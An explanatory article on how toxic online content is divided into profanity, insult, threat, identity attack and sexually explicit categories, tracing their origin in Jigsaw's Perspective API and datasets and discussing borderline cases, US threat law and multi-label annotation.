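# Categories of toxic online content: profanity, threats, insults, identity attacks and sexually explicit material

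## What is toxic content, and where did these categories come from?

The term "toxic content" covers online messages that insult, threaten or demean people, or that are rude enough to spoil a conversation for others. Website operators use the concept to decide which comments to hide or send to a moderator. Researchers use it to measure how much abuse a forum contains, and AI developers use it to filter language models' training text. The best-known definition comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that has run a free comment-scoring service, the Perspective API, since 2017. According to Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

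That definition covers messages as different as a stray swear word and a death threat. Jigsaw and many researchers therefore divide toxic content into categories, which some of them call attributes, subtypes or sublabels. Five recur: profanity, threat, insult, identity attack (hostility towards someone because of a group identity such as race or religion) and sexually explicit material. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, treat toxic content as one part of hate and harassment, a wider field that also includes stalking and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). Such conduct can do great damage without any rude words, and the five categories miss it because they concern the wording of a message.

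### Labels, raters and thresholds

A reply under a news story might read, "Shut your mouth, you d*mn idiot, or I'll come over and shut it for you." It contains a mild swear word, an insult and a threat. A label marks a message as belonging to a category, and the number of labels this reply receives depends on the labeling scheme.

In a multi-label scheme, each category is a separate yes-or-no question. The reply gets the labels profanity, insult and threat, but not identity attack or sexually explicit material. In a single-label scheme, each message goes into exactly one category. If the reply is labelled a threat, the insult and the profanity are not recorded, and any later count of insults in that collection will be too low. The five categories developed almost entirely through multi-label schemes.

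Raters, the people who read messages and label them, do not always agree. Suppose ten of them read the reply. Nine see an insult and six see a threat, but only four tick profanity, because the rest find the swear word too mild to count. The labels then depend on a threshold, the share of raters who must agree. If at least half must agree, the reply is labeled an insult and a threat. If three in ten are enough, it is also labeled profane. Classifiers, the programs that assign labels automatically, need a threshold too. They typically return a score between 0 and 1 for each category, and the user must decide what score is high enough for the label to apply.

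### From one question to five categories

The work that led to the categories began with a study of personal attacks on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and one another. The study, *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2017), was a collaboration between Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation, first released in 2016. Wikipedia's existing policy against personal attacks gave the researchers a standard. They assembled 63 million comments from 2004 to 2015 and paid raters to judge 115,737 of them, with at least ten raters for each comment. A comment counted as an attack if most of its raters judged it to be one.

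In a random sample, only 0.9% of comments passed that test, far too few to train a classifier well. The researchers therefore added comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks, about 17% of which passed. Raters also recorded whether an attack had a target and whether the comment was only quoting someone else's attack, but the study did not use those answers, and it did not distinguish threats from insults.

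Perspective, which opened to publishers in February 2017, also began with one measure. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, trace the project to a meeting between its developers and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The developers left convinced that abuse silences people or makes them give up on conversations. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, described a model that scored comments by how similar they were to comments that people had called toxic or likely to make them leave a discussion. Nieman Lab listed the New York Times, the Guardian, the Economist and Wikipedia as the first testers. The Times needed help because its moderators read about 11,000 comments a day before publication, and it lacked the capacity to open more than about a tenth of its articles to comments. Google named unsubstantial and off-topic comments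 as examples of what Perspective might detect next, but did not mention threats, insults or identity attacks.

Jigsaw introduced six labels for toxic comments in a 2018 contest on Kaggle, a site where programmers compete to build the best predictive model. The training data was roughly 160,000 Wikipedia comments, and a comment could have more than one label. The copy of the data in Hugging Face's *JigsawToxicityPred* keeps the original label names: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. According to the contest rules copied in *toxic comments classification*, entrants had to predict a probability for each label. The organisers scored each label separately and ranked entrants by the average of the six scores, so every label counted equally, however rare it was.

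Four of the six labels describe a kind of content, and they correspond to profanity, threat, insult and identity attack. The other two are "toxic", the overall category, and "severe toxic", a stronger degree of it. Jigsaw's *Research*, a list of the team's datasets, accordingly counts four sub-types in this collection. TensorFlow, a Google software project that distributes a copy, counts five because it includes severe toxicity.

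Sexually explicit material was added to these categories in 2019, with the much larger Civil Comments dataset. Civil Comments had been a commenting tool for about 50 English-language news sites. When it closed in 2017, its operators left the public comments in an open archive, and Jigsaw paid raters to label about two million of them. The version that TensorFlow distributes has seven labels: the earlier six, three of them renamed, plus one for sexually explicit content. The 2018 Kaggle files of the Wikipedia data held only a 0 or a 1 for each label, based on the majority of raters. Civil Comments gives the fraction of raters who chose each label, so users can set their own threshold and see how much the result depends on it.

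Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released this data for *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, which examines whether classifiers wrongly give high scores to harmless comments that mention groups such as gay people or Muslims. For that they needed the overall toxicity label, which applied to 8% of the comments, and a record of which groups each comment mentioned. They also asked raters about the categories but left those answers out of their analysis. The Kaggle contest built on the same data set the threshold for a toxic comment at half of the raters and offered the categories only as an extra for anyone who wished to study them, according to its data description, reproduced in *P3 ConversationsToxicityDetection*. A great deal of later research relies on these secondary labels.

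Perspective adopted the categories gradually. The documentation for *perspective package*, an add-on for the programming language R, describes a stage when only toxicity and severe toxicity were ready for general use. All five categories were still experimental, with less training data and less testing. A score for flirtation was also experimental, as were several models built on the New York Times's moderation records, including ones for attacks on an article's author, incoherence and spam. Rieder and Skop found that by 2021 insult, profanity, threat and identity attack had reached production, but sexually explicit content was not on their list. Jigsaw later presented it alongside the others. Flirtation and the newspaper's categories never became part of the standard set, which depended partly on what Jigsaw chose to develop and partly on what it had data for.

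The names shifted along the way, and the same category can appear under different headings in two studies:

| Category | Kaggle, 2018 | Civil Comments, 2019 | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | obscene | obscene | profanity |
| Threat | threat | threat | threat |
| Insult | insult | insult | insult |
| Identity attack | identity hate | identity attack | identity attack |
| Sexually explicit | (none) | sexual explicit | sexually explicit |

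"Obscene" is the label most likely to mislead, since in everyday English it suggests sex. Researchers generally take it to mean swearing. The analysis script *load perspective data*, for instance, checks Perspective's profanity score against the "obscene" label in Civil Comments. For a while Perspective offered separate models for profanity and obscenity, with the obscenity model trained on the New York Times records. The change from "identity hate" to "identity attack" also affected older data. TensorFlow renamed the fields in its copy of the 2018 collection to match Civil Comments, while Hugging Face kept the originals, so the same comments have different label names depending on where they were downloaded.

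### Why "toxic"?

"Toxic" is one of many terms that research on online comments uses for hateful or disrespectful remarks that poison a discussion, as Risch notes in *Toxicity*. The poison metaphor suited Jigsaw's purpose because it focuses on a comment's effect on the conversation rather than on whether the comment breaks a law or uses a banned word. Some evidence supported that focus. In a Wikimedia Foundation survey that Wulczyn and colleagues cite, 54% of people who had experienced online harassment reported taking less part in the project where it happened.

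Defining toxicity by whether it is likely to make people leave has a drawback, however. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which toxic content held people's attention. In one experiment, removing it from social media feeds reduced the time users spent there. In another study, toxic conversations on Twitter drew larger and deeper trees of replies than others. The target of an insult may leave while onlookers stay to watch, so these findings do not refute the Wikimedia survey. They show that whether a comment is "likely to make someone leave" depends on who is reading, and a rater who sees only the text has to guess.

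Before running a large survey on how people judge comments, Kumar and colleagues needed a term that participants would understand broadly. They found no agreed practice to follow, so they tested three words. They recruited 300 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and divided them into groups of 100. Each group answered an open question about what they look for when deciding whether a post is "offensive", "hateful" or "toxic", with a different word for each group. The researchers left out "abusive" because it also makes people think of online fraud and material about drugs or self-harm. After removing people who failed attention checks, they had 225 answers. Two coders sorted these into themes, and an answer could belong to several. Their agreement was high, with a kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of about 0.9 or above for each word.

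| Theme in the answers | "Offensive" (72 people) | "Hateful" (74) | "Toxic" (79) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting, demeaning or derogatory | 42–44% | 55% | 58–62% |
| Identity attack, hate speech or racism | 33–35% | 39–41% | 33–34% |
| Profane or obscene | 21% | 12% | 19% |
| Threatening or intimidating | 11% | 11% | 16% |
| Not constructive or off-topic | 3% | 0% | 9–11% |
| None of these | 29–32% | 20–22% | 19–20% |

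Kumar and colleagues concluded that "toxic" had a broader meaning than "hateful" or "offensive" and adopted it. The figures support them, but only narrowly. People associated "hateful" more with identity attacks and less with swearing. But they mentioned profanity slightly more often for "offensive" than for "toxic", and only about 13 people associated "toxic" with threats, compared with 8 for each of the other words. The clearest difference is that people also used "toxic" for comments that are off-topic or contribute nothing, which hardly anyone associated with the other two terms. None of the five categories covers such comments.

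The table shows no theme of sexually explicit material for any of the three words, although insults, identity attacks, profanity and threats all emerged from people's descriptions of toxic comments. Sexual material may be rare in the discussions that the participants had in mind. Still, this category, which Jigsaw added last, has the least support as part of what people ordinarily mean by "toxic".

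### The end of Perspective

At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and it eventually supported 18 languages. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers tested it as a baseline against other classifiers in 83 of them, used it to measure online discussion in 50, to evaluate language models in 61, and to filter those models' training text in 29. The other 18 were critiques. Researchers adopted Perspective largely because it was free, fast and easy to call. Once enough studies had used it, new studies had to use it too if they wanted comparable results.

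Jigsaw will close Perspective on December 31, 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw stopped taking new requests for access in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another service. After the closure, nobody will be able to rerun an old study's scores or apply the same models to new text. To preserve a fixed point of comparison, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They have also asked Jigsaw to publish the models and the instructions given to raters.

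The categories will outlast the service. The Wikipedia and Civil Comments collections remain free to download, and the most widely used open-source alternative, Detoxify, was trained on Jigsaw's Kaggle data and so uses its definition of toxicity. Google still sells something close to the original set in Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, which has separate scores for toxic, insult, profanity, derogatory, sexual and violent content. "Derogatory" is another name for identity attack, but "violent" covers more than threats, including descriptions of violence and gore that threaten nobody. The definition of "toxic" keeps the words "rude", "disrespectful" and "unreasonable" but drops the part about leaving a discussion. OpenAI's moderation service uses thirteen categories of its own.

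## What does each category cover, and where are its borders?

The names of the five categories are clear enough for most messages, but in borderline cases the right label depends on whose wording the rater has followed. Three versions of the wording matter here. The documentation for the R package *peRspective* contains the definitions that Perspective's users see. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) reproduce the questionnaire that their team at Google gave to raters of Civil Comments messages. Kumar and colleagues wrote a third version for their survey, in which 17,280 people judged 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Participants got one example of each category instead of a definition.

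### Profanity

Perspective's users and the raters in the Google study had the same definition of profanity: swear words, curse words, or other obscene or profane language. "Where's the d*mn bus?" is a clear case. "Where's the darned bus?" falls just outside the definition for most people, because speakers use "darned" to avoid the swear word. The definition doesn't list specific words, so raters have to decide whether "hell" or "crap" is strong enough to count.

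A comment can be profane without being hostile or having a target. Goyal and colleagues showed their raters this with examples that included an exclamation of surprise and a delighted thank-you for sharing a post, each containing a strong swear word. Neither is an insult, but "f*** you", which uses the same word, is both profane and an insult. A profanity label therefore describes only a message's vocabulary, so a count of profane comments doesn't measure how many are hostile.

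Friendly swearing fits poorly under the umbrella term "toxic". Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one likely to make someone leave the discussion, and hardly anyone leaves because a stranger swore happily. Kumar and colleagues examined comments that Perspective had scored as toxic but their participants had not found toxic. Profanity accounted for 82% of them, and a typical one jokingly complained about how complicated slang is. Perspective's severe toxicity score was partly a remedy for this. According to *peRspective*, it reacts much less to positive uses of curse words because the model was trained on comments that raters had called "very toxic".

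Deliberate misspellings are a smaller difficulty. Most readers recognise "sh1t" at once, but a program that looks for exact words will miss it. *Capturing Covertly Toxic Speech via Crowdsourcing* (Nario, Lees and colleagues, 2021) classes such misspellings and code words as "obfuscation", one of several ways of hiding an offence. Its raters chose this label for about a quarter of the comments they judged covertly offensive.

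Reclaimed slurs are harder to classify. A slur is a term of contempt for a group, but some members of the group reclaim it by using it among themselves with affection or defiance. Suppose one gay man writes to another, "Happy birthday, you old q***r." The message isn't hostile, so it is not an identity attack. It is profane if slurs count as "obscene or profane language", which is unclear under both sets of instructions. A rater who sees only the text may also not know that the two men are friends, or that the writer is gay.

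Mistakes here affect some groups more than others. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which Perspective was more likely to score harmless tweets by drag queens as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists. They also point out that a comment can seem harmless within a group and toxic to outsiders, or the other way round, which is why they recruited raters from the groups under discussion.

### Insult

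*peRspective* defines an insult as an insulting, inflammatory or negative comment towards a person or a group of people. Google Cloud defines its insult category in nearly the same words, and Goyal and colleagues add "stereotyping" to the list. "You're an idiot" is a clear case. "This idiotic phone has died again" falls just outside the category, because a phone is not a person. Rude words can also be affectionate. Kumar and colleagues found that Perspective gave a high toxicity score to a comment calling someone's "stupid" tongue the cutest thing.

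The word "negative" makes this definition much wider than the everyday meaning of "insult". "The minister handled the flood badly" is negative towards a person, but few people would call it an insult. A rater who applied the definition literally would have to label most criticism of politicians as insults. To illustrate a Perspective toxicity score of about 0.5, Kumar and colleagues chose a complaint that both main US parties are bad and that neither is good merely because the other is worse. This is ordinary political argument, but it is also negative towards two large groups of people.

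Goyal and colleagues encouraged raters to interpret "insult" broadly, telling them to answer "yes" or "I'm not sure" rather than "no" when in doubt. They gave no such advice for the questions on profanity, threats and identity attacks. If a study using these instructions finds more insults than threats, this difference may explain part of the gap.

Most disputes over insults concern the line between attacking an idea and showing contempt for a person. "That argument is garbage" is harsh criticism, while "You're garbage" is an insult. "Only a fool would believe that argument" falls between the two because it is grammatically about the argument but calls everyone who accepts it a fool, quite possibly including the person it replies to. Accusations are also hard to classify. "You're lying" is negative towards a person, but it may be true and relevant, and the definition makes no exception for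 true statements. The example in the survey by Kumar and colleagues, which calls someone an "absolutely disgusting hypocrite", avoids this problem because it combines an accusation with open contempt.

The label doesn't depend on the target's role in the conversation. Calling a film star an idiot and calling the previous commenter an idiot are both insults, although only the commenter is likely to leave the discussion as a result. According to *peRspective*, however, Perspective's experimental New York Times models scored attacks on a fellow commenter separately from attacks on an article's author. They also had a score for inflammatory comments, which the insult category includes.

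A comment can also be insulting without rude words, as in "Well done, you've read the headline. Next time, try the article." *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (2020) presents a dataset designed for comments like this. It has labels for condescension, dismissiveness, sarcasm, hostility, antagonism and unfair generalisation, along with an overall judgement of whether the comment belongs in a healthy conversation. In the five-category scheme, raters can only label a condescending comment as an insult or leave it unlabelled, and those who look for rude words will leave it unlabelled.

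Raters need good instructions to label even the clearest cases correctly. Nario and colleagues asked raters to separate openly offensive comments from covertly offensive ones, and included "Peter is an idiot" as a test. With the first version of the instructions, 43% of answers were wrong. The error rate fell to 5% after the researchers asked raters to first consider whether they could point to a toxic or threatening word, and whether the text might seem derogatory to a community it didn't name.

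### Threat

The definition in *peRspective* is narrow. A threat describes an intention to inflict pain, injury or violence on a person or group. Goyal and colleagues told their raters to look for language that is threatening, or that encourages violence or harm, including self-harm. The difference matters because messages about harm do at least four different things:

| What the writer does | Example | Perspective's definition, read literally | Instructions of Goyal and colleagues |
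|---|---|---|---|
| States an intention to harm | "Post that again and I'll come round and slap you." | Threat | Threat |
| Calls on others to harm | "Somebody should go round and slap him." | Not a threat | Threat |
| Wishes harm on someone | "I hope you fall down the stairs." | Not a threat | Unclear |
| Encourages self-harm | "Do us all a favour and go and hurt yourself." | Not a threat | Threat |

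Under the wider instructions, it is unclear whether the wish counts as a threat, because nobody in the message proposes to do anything. A rater who takes "threatening" to mean "frightening to receive" may label it a threat, while one who looks for a plan or a call to act will not.

Ordinary readers seem closer to the wide definition. Kumar and colleagues gave their participants only one example of a threat, a promise to beat someone up for commenting again, which fits the narrow definition. But participants also applied the threat label to a comment telling supposed members of the "Deep State" to jump off a bridge, even though its writer announced no intention to hurt anyone.

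Goyal and colleagues' wide wording covers both threatening language and encouraging harm with a single answer. A "yes" in the data therefore doesn't show whether the writer promised violence, urged it on others or told a stranger to hurt himself. The difference matters because a promise of violence may need a call to the police, while a message telling someone to hurt himself may need somebody to check on the person who received it.

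Perspective's models learned from raters' answers, not from the published definition of a threat. If the raters' instructions were broader than that definition, a message may get a high threat score because it encourages violence, even if its writer doesn't intend to commit any. A user who has read only the published definition will misinterpret that score.

Some messages fall outside both definitions despite their wording. "My sister will kill me if I'm late" is a figure of speech, and "We'll destroy you on Saturday" is normal in comments under a football report. "I'll see you in court" is a threat in everyday English, but it fails the narrow definition because the harm is not physical. The wider definition mentions "harm" without limiting it to bodily harm, so a rater could reasonably label "I'll tell your boss what you wrote" as a threat or not.

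Veiled threats create the opposite difficulty. Adult readers understand the intention behind "Lovely house you have. Shame if something happened to it", though no single word reveals it. Nario and colleagues call this "masked harm". The two preparatory questions improved their raters' other answers, but the raters kept missing veiled threats and did better only when the instructions included a table of types with examples. Kumar and colleagues found a similar gap in Perspective, where threats made up 9% of the comments that the tool scored low but participants found toxic. In one of these threats, the commenter described killing people in the tone of household advice.

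### Threats and incitement in US law

"Threat" and "incitement" are also legal terms. In the United States, the First Amendment protects most speech, including much that a moderator would delete. "True threats" and incitement are exceptions, and the Supreme Court has set a test for each.

The leading recent case on threats is *Counterman v. Colorado*. Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. She never replied and repeatedly blocked him, but each time he opened a new account. U.S. Courts' *Facts and Case Summary* quotes several of the messages. Some were friendly, such as an offer to fetch her something from the shop. In others he asked whether he had just seen her in a white jeep, or told her she was no good for human relations and should die. She believed he was threatening her life. A jury convicted him under a Colorado stalking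 law, and he was sentenced to 54 months.

Most of these messages would get no label if each were sorted separately into the five categories. The offer from the shop is friendly, and the message about the jeep only asks a question. The message telling her to die doesn't meet Perspective's definition of a threat because Counterman did not say he would do anything, though many raters would label it a threat under broader instructions. Labeling each message separately also leaves out the number of messages, the new accounts and the signs that he was watching her, which were much of what made the messages frightening.

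The Colorado courts had asked whether reasonable people would take the messages as a threat. In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled seven to two that this test was not enough. Howe explains in *Justices throw out Colorado man's stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute* that prosecutors must show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker knew others could regard his words as threatening violence and sent them anyway. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that people would otherwise hold back harmless remarks for fear of being misread and sent to prison. The Court sent the case back for the state courts to apply the right test, and did not find that Counterman's messages were harmless.

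The justices disagreed about how much the speaker's state of mind should matter. Justice Sonia Sotomayor suggested that recklessness was too low a bar for prosecuting "heated words" at a time of intense polarisation. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in dissent, argued that a threat does the same damage whatever its author was thinking, and she thought the law already protected harmless speech well enough. She wrote that a true threat must express an intent to commit unlawful violence against a particular person or group, and that a reasonable listener who knows the full context must find it threatening.

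A rater judges whether a comment would look like a threat to a reasonable reader, which resembles the test that the Colorado courts used. The Supreme Court found that test insufficient, even in a case built on two years of messages. A rater usually has only one comment and no evidence about what its author knew.

The test for calls to violence comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had said at a rally that there might have to be some revenge if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him under a law against advocating violence as a means of political reform. The Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Ohio's law did not include these requirements, so the Court struck it down and reversed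 the conviction.

The comment "Somebody should go round and slap him", posted under a news story for strangers to read, will rarely meet that test, because no particular person is about to act on it and probably nobody will. It still deserves a threat label under the instructions that Goyal and colleagues used, and a moderator may have good reason to remove it. Encouraging self-harm doesn't fit either test neatly, since the writer isn't expressing an intent to commit violence or urging anyone to attack others.

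Prosecutors may also see a threat where a rater would see nothing. In August 2026, according to a scathing Techdirt post, the US Department of Justice was still pursuing the former FBI director James Comey over a photograph of seashells arranged to read "8647". Prosecutors treated it as a true threat against Donald Trump, the 47th president. Techdirt's writer countered that "86" is bar and restaurant slang for throwing out a customer or taking a dish off the menu. A charge is not a conviction, but the case shows how much a judgement can depend on context that a labelling scheme does not record. A threat label is a reason for someone to look at a message, but it does not prove a crime, and a message without one may still be unlawful.

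### Identity attack

*peRspective* defines an identity attack as a negative or hateful comment targeting someone because of their identity, such as "People from that country are all thieves." The border with insults depends largely on why the person is targeted. Calling a Hindu man an idiot over his parking is an insult, since his religion has nothing to do with it, but telling him that Hindus cannot park is both an insult and an identity attack.

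Mentioning a group is not an attack. "I'm a Muslim and I think the new bus lanes are a mistake" contains nothing negative about Muslims. People rarely confuse the two, but software often has. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* reports that Perspective gave a harmless sentence, in which the writer offers his story "as a gay man", a toxicity score of 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French. The meaning was the same in all three languages, so the variation must come from the models, and AlgorithmWatch suspected differences in their training data. These results are old and measure overall toxicity, not identity attack, but they show why a high score for a comment about a minority should be checked.

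Definitions of an identity attack differ on whether the target is a person or a group. Perspective's definition refers to "someone", while Goyal and colleagues asked their raters about comments against "a group of people". Telling one woman "Go back to your own country" clearly fits Perspective's definition but fits the other only by implication. When a teenager calls a phone "so gay", nobody in the conversation is a target, but the teenager has used a group's name as a word for something bad. A rater thinking of the group will probably flag that comment, while one thinking of individuals will not.

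The definitions of identity attack leave open, by design, which identities count. Goyal and colleagues listed race or ethnicity, religion, gender, nationality or citizenship, disability, age and sexual orientation, but said the list was incomplete. Google Cloud refers to identity "and/or protected attributes", a phrase borrowed from discrimination law. Neither wording settles whether a political party, a profession or a football club's supporters qualify. Participants in the survey by Kumar and colleagues labelled the "Deep State" comment an identity attack as well as a threat, although the "Deep State" is at most a political grouping. The researchers, however, separated identity from politics when they sorted the toxic comments that Perspective had scored low, putting 39% under identity attacks and another 17% under a political heading.

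A comment can be read as an identity attack even if it names no listed identity. Kumar and colleagues give several examples of racism and sexism in comments that participants rated slightly or moderately toxic, including a prediction that kids in hoodies would be the criminals of the future. Readers who know the American stereotype of young Black men in hoodies will see a racial attack, while others may see a complaint about teenagers.

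Criticism of ideas and institutions is not an identity attack, just as it is not an insult. "The bishops covered it up" accuses particular officials, whereas "Catholics are liars" attacks everyone who shares a religion. "That church's teaching on women is backward" is harder to classify because it criticizes a doctrine that many believers regard as part of who they are. None of the three sets of instructions has a rule for such comments.

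Polite stereotypes are the hardest cases for this category. Nario and colleagues describe a comment whose writer is surprised to hear that someone studies engineering, because he always pictures engineers as men. Perspective gave it a toxicity score of 0.28, and gave 0.16 to a claim that minorities cannot really be oppressed because so many people pretend to belong to one. "You are an idiot" scored 0.98. Neither of the low-scoring comments contains a rude word, and their writers might sincerely deny any hostility. Nario and colleagues call this kind of subtle discrimination "microaggression", and stress that it can be unintentional and still do harm when it accumulates.

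The engineering comment may also be an identity attack, depending on which word of the definition a rater emphasizes. It may not be "hateful", but it is arguably "discriminatory", which is enough under the instructions of Goyal and colleagues. However, those instructions mention stereotyping under insults, not identity attacks, so a careful rater might label the comment only as an insult. A study that counted only identity attacks would then miss it.

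Nario and colleagues looked for veiled attacks in Civil Comments by selecting messages that some raters had marked as identity attacks but that Perspective had given low toxicity scores. New raters then judged these messages. About 38% of the new judgements were "covertly offensive", 11% "overtly offensive" and 50% "not offensive". Because of how the messages were selected, these figures can't be used to estimate how common veiled attacks are. But they show that a low toxicity score is weak evidence that a comment about a group is harmless.

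People often use "identity attack" and "hate speech" interchangeably, which does little harm in everyday talk but can in law. Countries that punish hate speech set their own thresholds and lists of protected groups by statute, so a comment labeled an identity attack may be a crime in one country and lawful in another. The United States has no general exception to free speech for hateful remarks. The films in the *Brandenburg* case contained crude abuse of Black people and calls to send Jews to Israel, which would all be labeled identity attacks today. The U.S. Supreme Court recorded these remarks among the facts but did not make them part of its test, which depends only on whether speech is both directed to producing imminent lawbreaking and likely to produce it.

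### Sexually explicit material

Perspective's sexually explicit category covers references to sexual acts, body parts or other lewd content, according to *peRspective*. A graphic description of sex clearly belongs in it, but "They spent the weekend together" does not, because it only hints at sex. As with profanity, the definition requires neither a target nor ill will, and taken literally it includes sex education and medical news. Kumar and colleagues found a line of medical news about pollution and the size of male genitals that Perspective had scored as toxic but participants had not.

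Profanity can be confused with sexually explicit material because several common English swear words refer literally to sex. In "Where's the f***ing bus?" the word only adds emphasis, so the message is profane but not sexually explicit in any useful sense. Flirting is also close to this category. Perspective's flirtation score covered pickup lines, compliments on someone's appearance and subtle innuendo. "You look lovely in that photo" is flirtatious by that definition, but not sexually explicit.

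Sexual harassment differs from sexually explicit material in that it is unwanted conduct towards a person and need not contain any explicit language. "I know which bus you take. Sit next to me tomorrow and smile this time" mentions no sexual act or body part, yet it could frighten the woman who receives it. Two adults may also exchange very explicit messages that both enjoy, which is not harassment. A rater can usually recognise explicit content from the words alone, but to recognise harassment they need to know who is writing to whom, whether the recipient has objected, and how often it has happened before.

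Kumar and colleagues asked participants about "sexual harassment", with a demand for nude pictures as the example. They added this category because no sexual theme had emerged from their pilot study. Participants applied it to 18% of comments. That figure doesn't measure the share of comments that are sexually explicit, because a news report about anatomy would count as explicit but not as harassment, while the message about the bus would count as harassment but not as explicit.

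The same goes for judgements of how serious such comments are. People who consider sexual harassment severe, such as a stranger's demand for pictures, may not mind a crude joke or explicit language between willing adults. Studies of the two categories can be compared only for messages that belong to both, such as an unwanted explicit proposal to a particular person.

Some comments are still hard to classify. One that Perspective had scored low and participants had found toxic invited anyone to meet for sex and swap nude pictures, and included a link. It is sexual and unwelcome, but it singles nobody out and looks more like advertising than harassment. Some studies avoid the question by leaving out sexual content. Goyal and colleagues asked only about profanity, insults, threats and identity attacks, so their results don't apply to sexual content of either kind, even though the collection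 their comments came from has a label for it.

The table sets the five categories side by side, using the published definitions and noting where raters' instructions go further.

| Category | What triggers the label | Is a target needed? | Commonest confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | A swear word or other obscene expression | No | Taking friendly or untargeted swearing for hostility |
| Insult | Contempt or negativity towards a person or group | Yes | Taking harsh criticism of an idea for contempt towards a person |
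| Threat | A stated intention to cause physical harm; in wider instructions, also encouragement of violence or self-harm | Yes, a person or group | Taking a wish or a figure of speech for an intention |
| Identity attack | Hostility or discrimination based on group identity | Yes, a group or one of its members | Taking a mention of a group for an attack on it |
| Sexually explicit | A reference to sexual acts or body parts, or other lewd content | No | Treating it as the same thing as sexual harassment |

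## Why can one message belong to several categories?

One message can belong to several of the five categories because they are based on different aspects of a message. Profanity is defined by the words the writer uses. Insults and threats are defined by what the writer does to someone, such as showing contempt for them or promising to hurt them. Identity attacks are defined by why the writer chose that target, and sexually explicit material is defined by what the text is about.

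### One message, five answers

A multi-label scheme records the answers as a row of ones and zeros. Suppose an angry neighbour writes, "Move your d*mn car, you halfwit, or I'll break your fingers." The message is profane, threatening and insulting, but it is neither an identity attack nor sexually explicit, so its row is 1 1 1 0 0. Each line of the table below shows the original message with one change.

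| Change to the message | Profanity | Insult | Threat | Identity attack | Sexually explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete "d*mn" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "you halfwit" becomes "sir" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "I'll break your fingers" becomes "I'll miss my train" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "you halfwit" becomes "you typical Belgian halfwit" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Move your d*mn car" becomes "Stop having sex in your d*mn car" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

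Each category has its own yes-or-no value, and every edit changes one value and leaves the other four unchanged. The five values allow 32 combinations, while a single-label scheme allows only six outcomes, one for each category and one for "none of these".

Insult and identity attack are harder to separate than the table suggests. "You Belgians can't park" is an identity attack without a rude word. It is also an insult under Perspective's wide definition. Read literally, that definition makes almost every identity attack an insult, but labels in practice don't follow it so strictly. In *Overlapping Toxic Sentiment Classification using Deep Neural Architectures*, Saeed, Shahzad and Kamiran trained a classifier on the Wikipedia comments. In one of the few short examples they showed, it labelled a sentence calling all Muslims terrorists as identity hate but not as an insult.

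Other instructions make profanity and insults overlap. In *Hate, Obscenity, and Insults*, Alshamrani, Abusnaina and colleagues (2021) studied comments under children's videos on YouTube. They called a comment obscene if it was sexually offensive or used socially offensive words, and an insult if it directed such language at another user, the video's publisher or anyone else. Under these definitions, every insult is also obscene, and a politely worded put-down does not count as an insult.

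### Who is the target, and how open is the abuse?

In *Understanding Abuse*, Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017) set out to explain why datasets of abusive language contradicted one another. One research team had treated racist and sexist remarks as a kind of insult, while another had called similar remarks hate speech or derogatory language. Some messages labelled as hate speech in one dataset would have been labelled only as offensive in another. Waseem and colleagues proposed asking whether the abuse is directed at a particular person or entity or at a generalised group, and whether it is explicit or so implicit that a reader needs context to recognise it.

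The two questions produce four combinations, shown here with invented examples:

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | "You're a fool, Peter." | "Did you work that out all by yourself, Peter?" |
| Generalised | "The Welsh are fools." | "Lock up your bikes, the Welsh are in town." |

All four messages are insults under Perspective's wide definition, and the two about the Welsh are also identity attacks. Threats can also be open or veiled. The target and openness of the abuse therefore vary separately from its category, and a rater has to judge each of the three.

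Toxic comments vary in whether they are targeted and in what they say. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) examined a random sample of 500 toxic comments and found that 44.8% were targeted and 55.2% generalised. Insults made up 63.4%, identity attacks 14.2% and threats of violence 5.5%. Another 12% told someone to leave the conversation, which fits none of the five categories unless the writer is also rude.

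The share of abusive posts that are explicit depends heavily on the dataset. *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022) compares two sets of abusive posts from the COVID-19 pandemic. It counts a post as explicit if it contains profanity, an insult or rudeness that a reader could recognise without knowing about the pandemic. By this definition, 85% of the abusive posts in one set were explicit, compared with 8% in the other. A typical implicit post insisted on calling the disease "wuhanvirus". Profanity and identity attacks could therefore overlap often in the first set but hardly ever in the second, even though both sets are about the same events.

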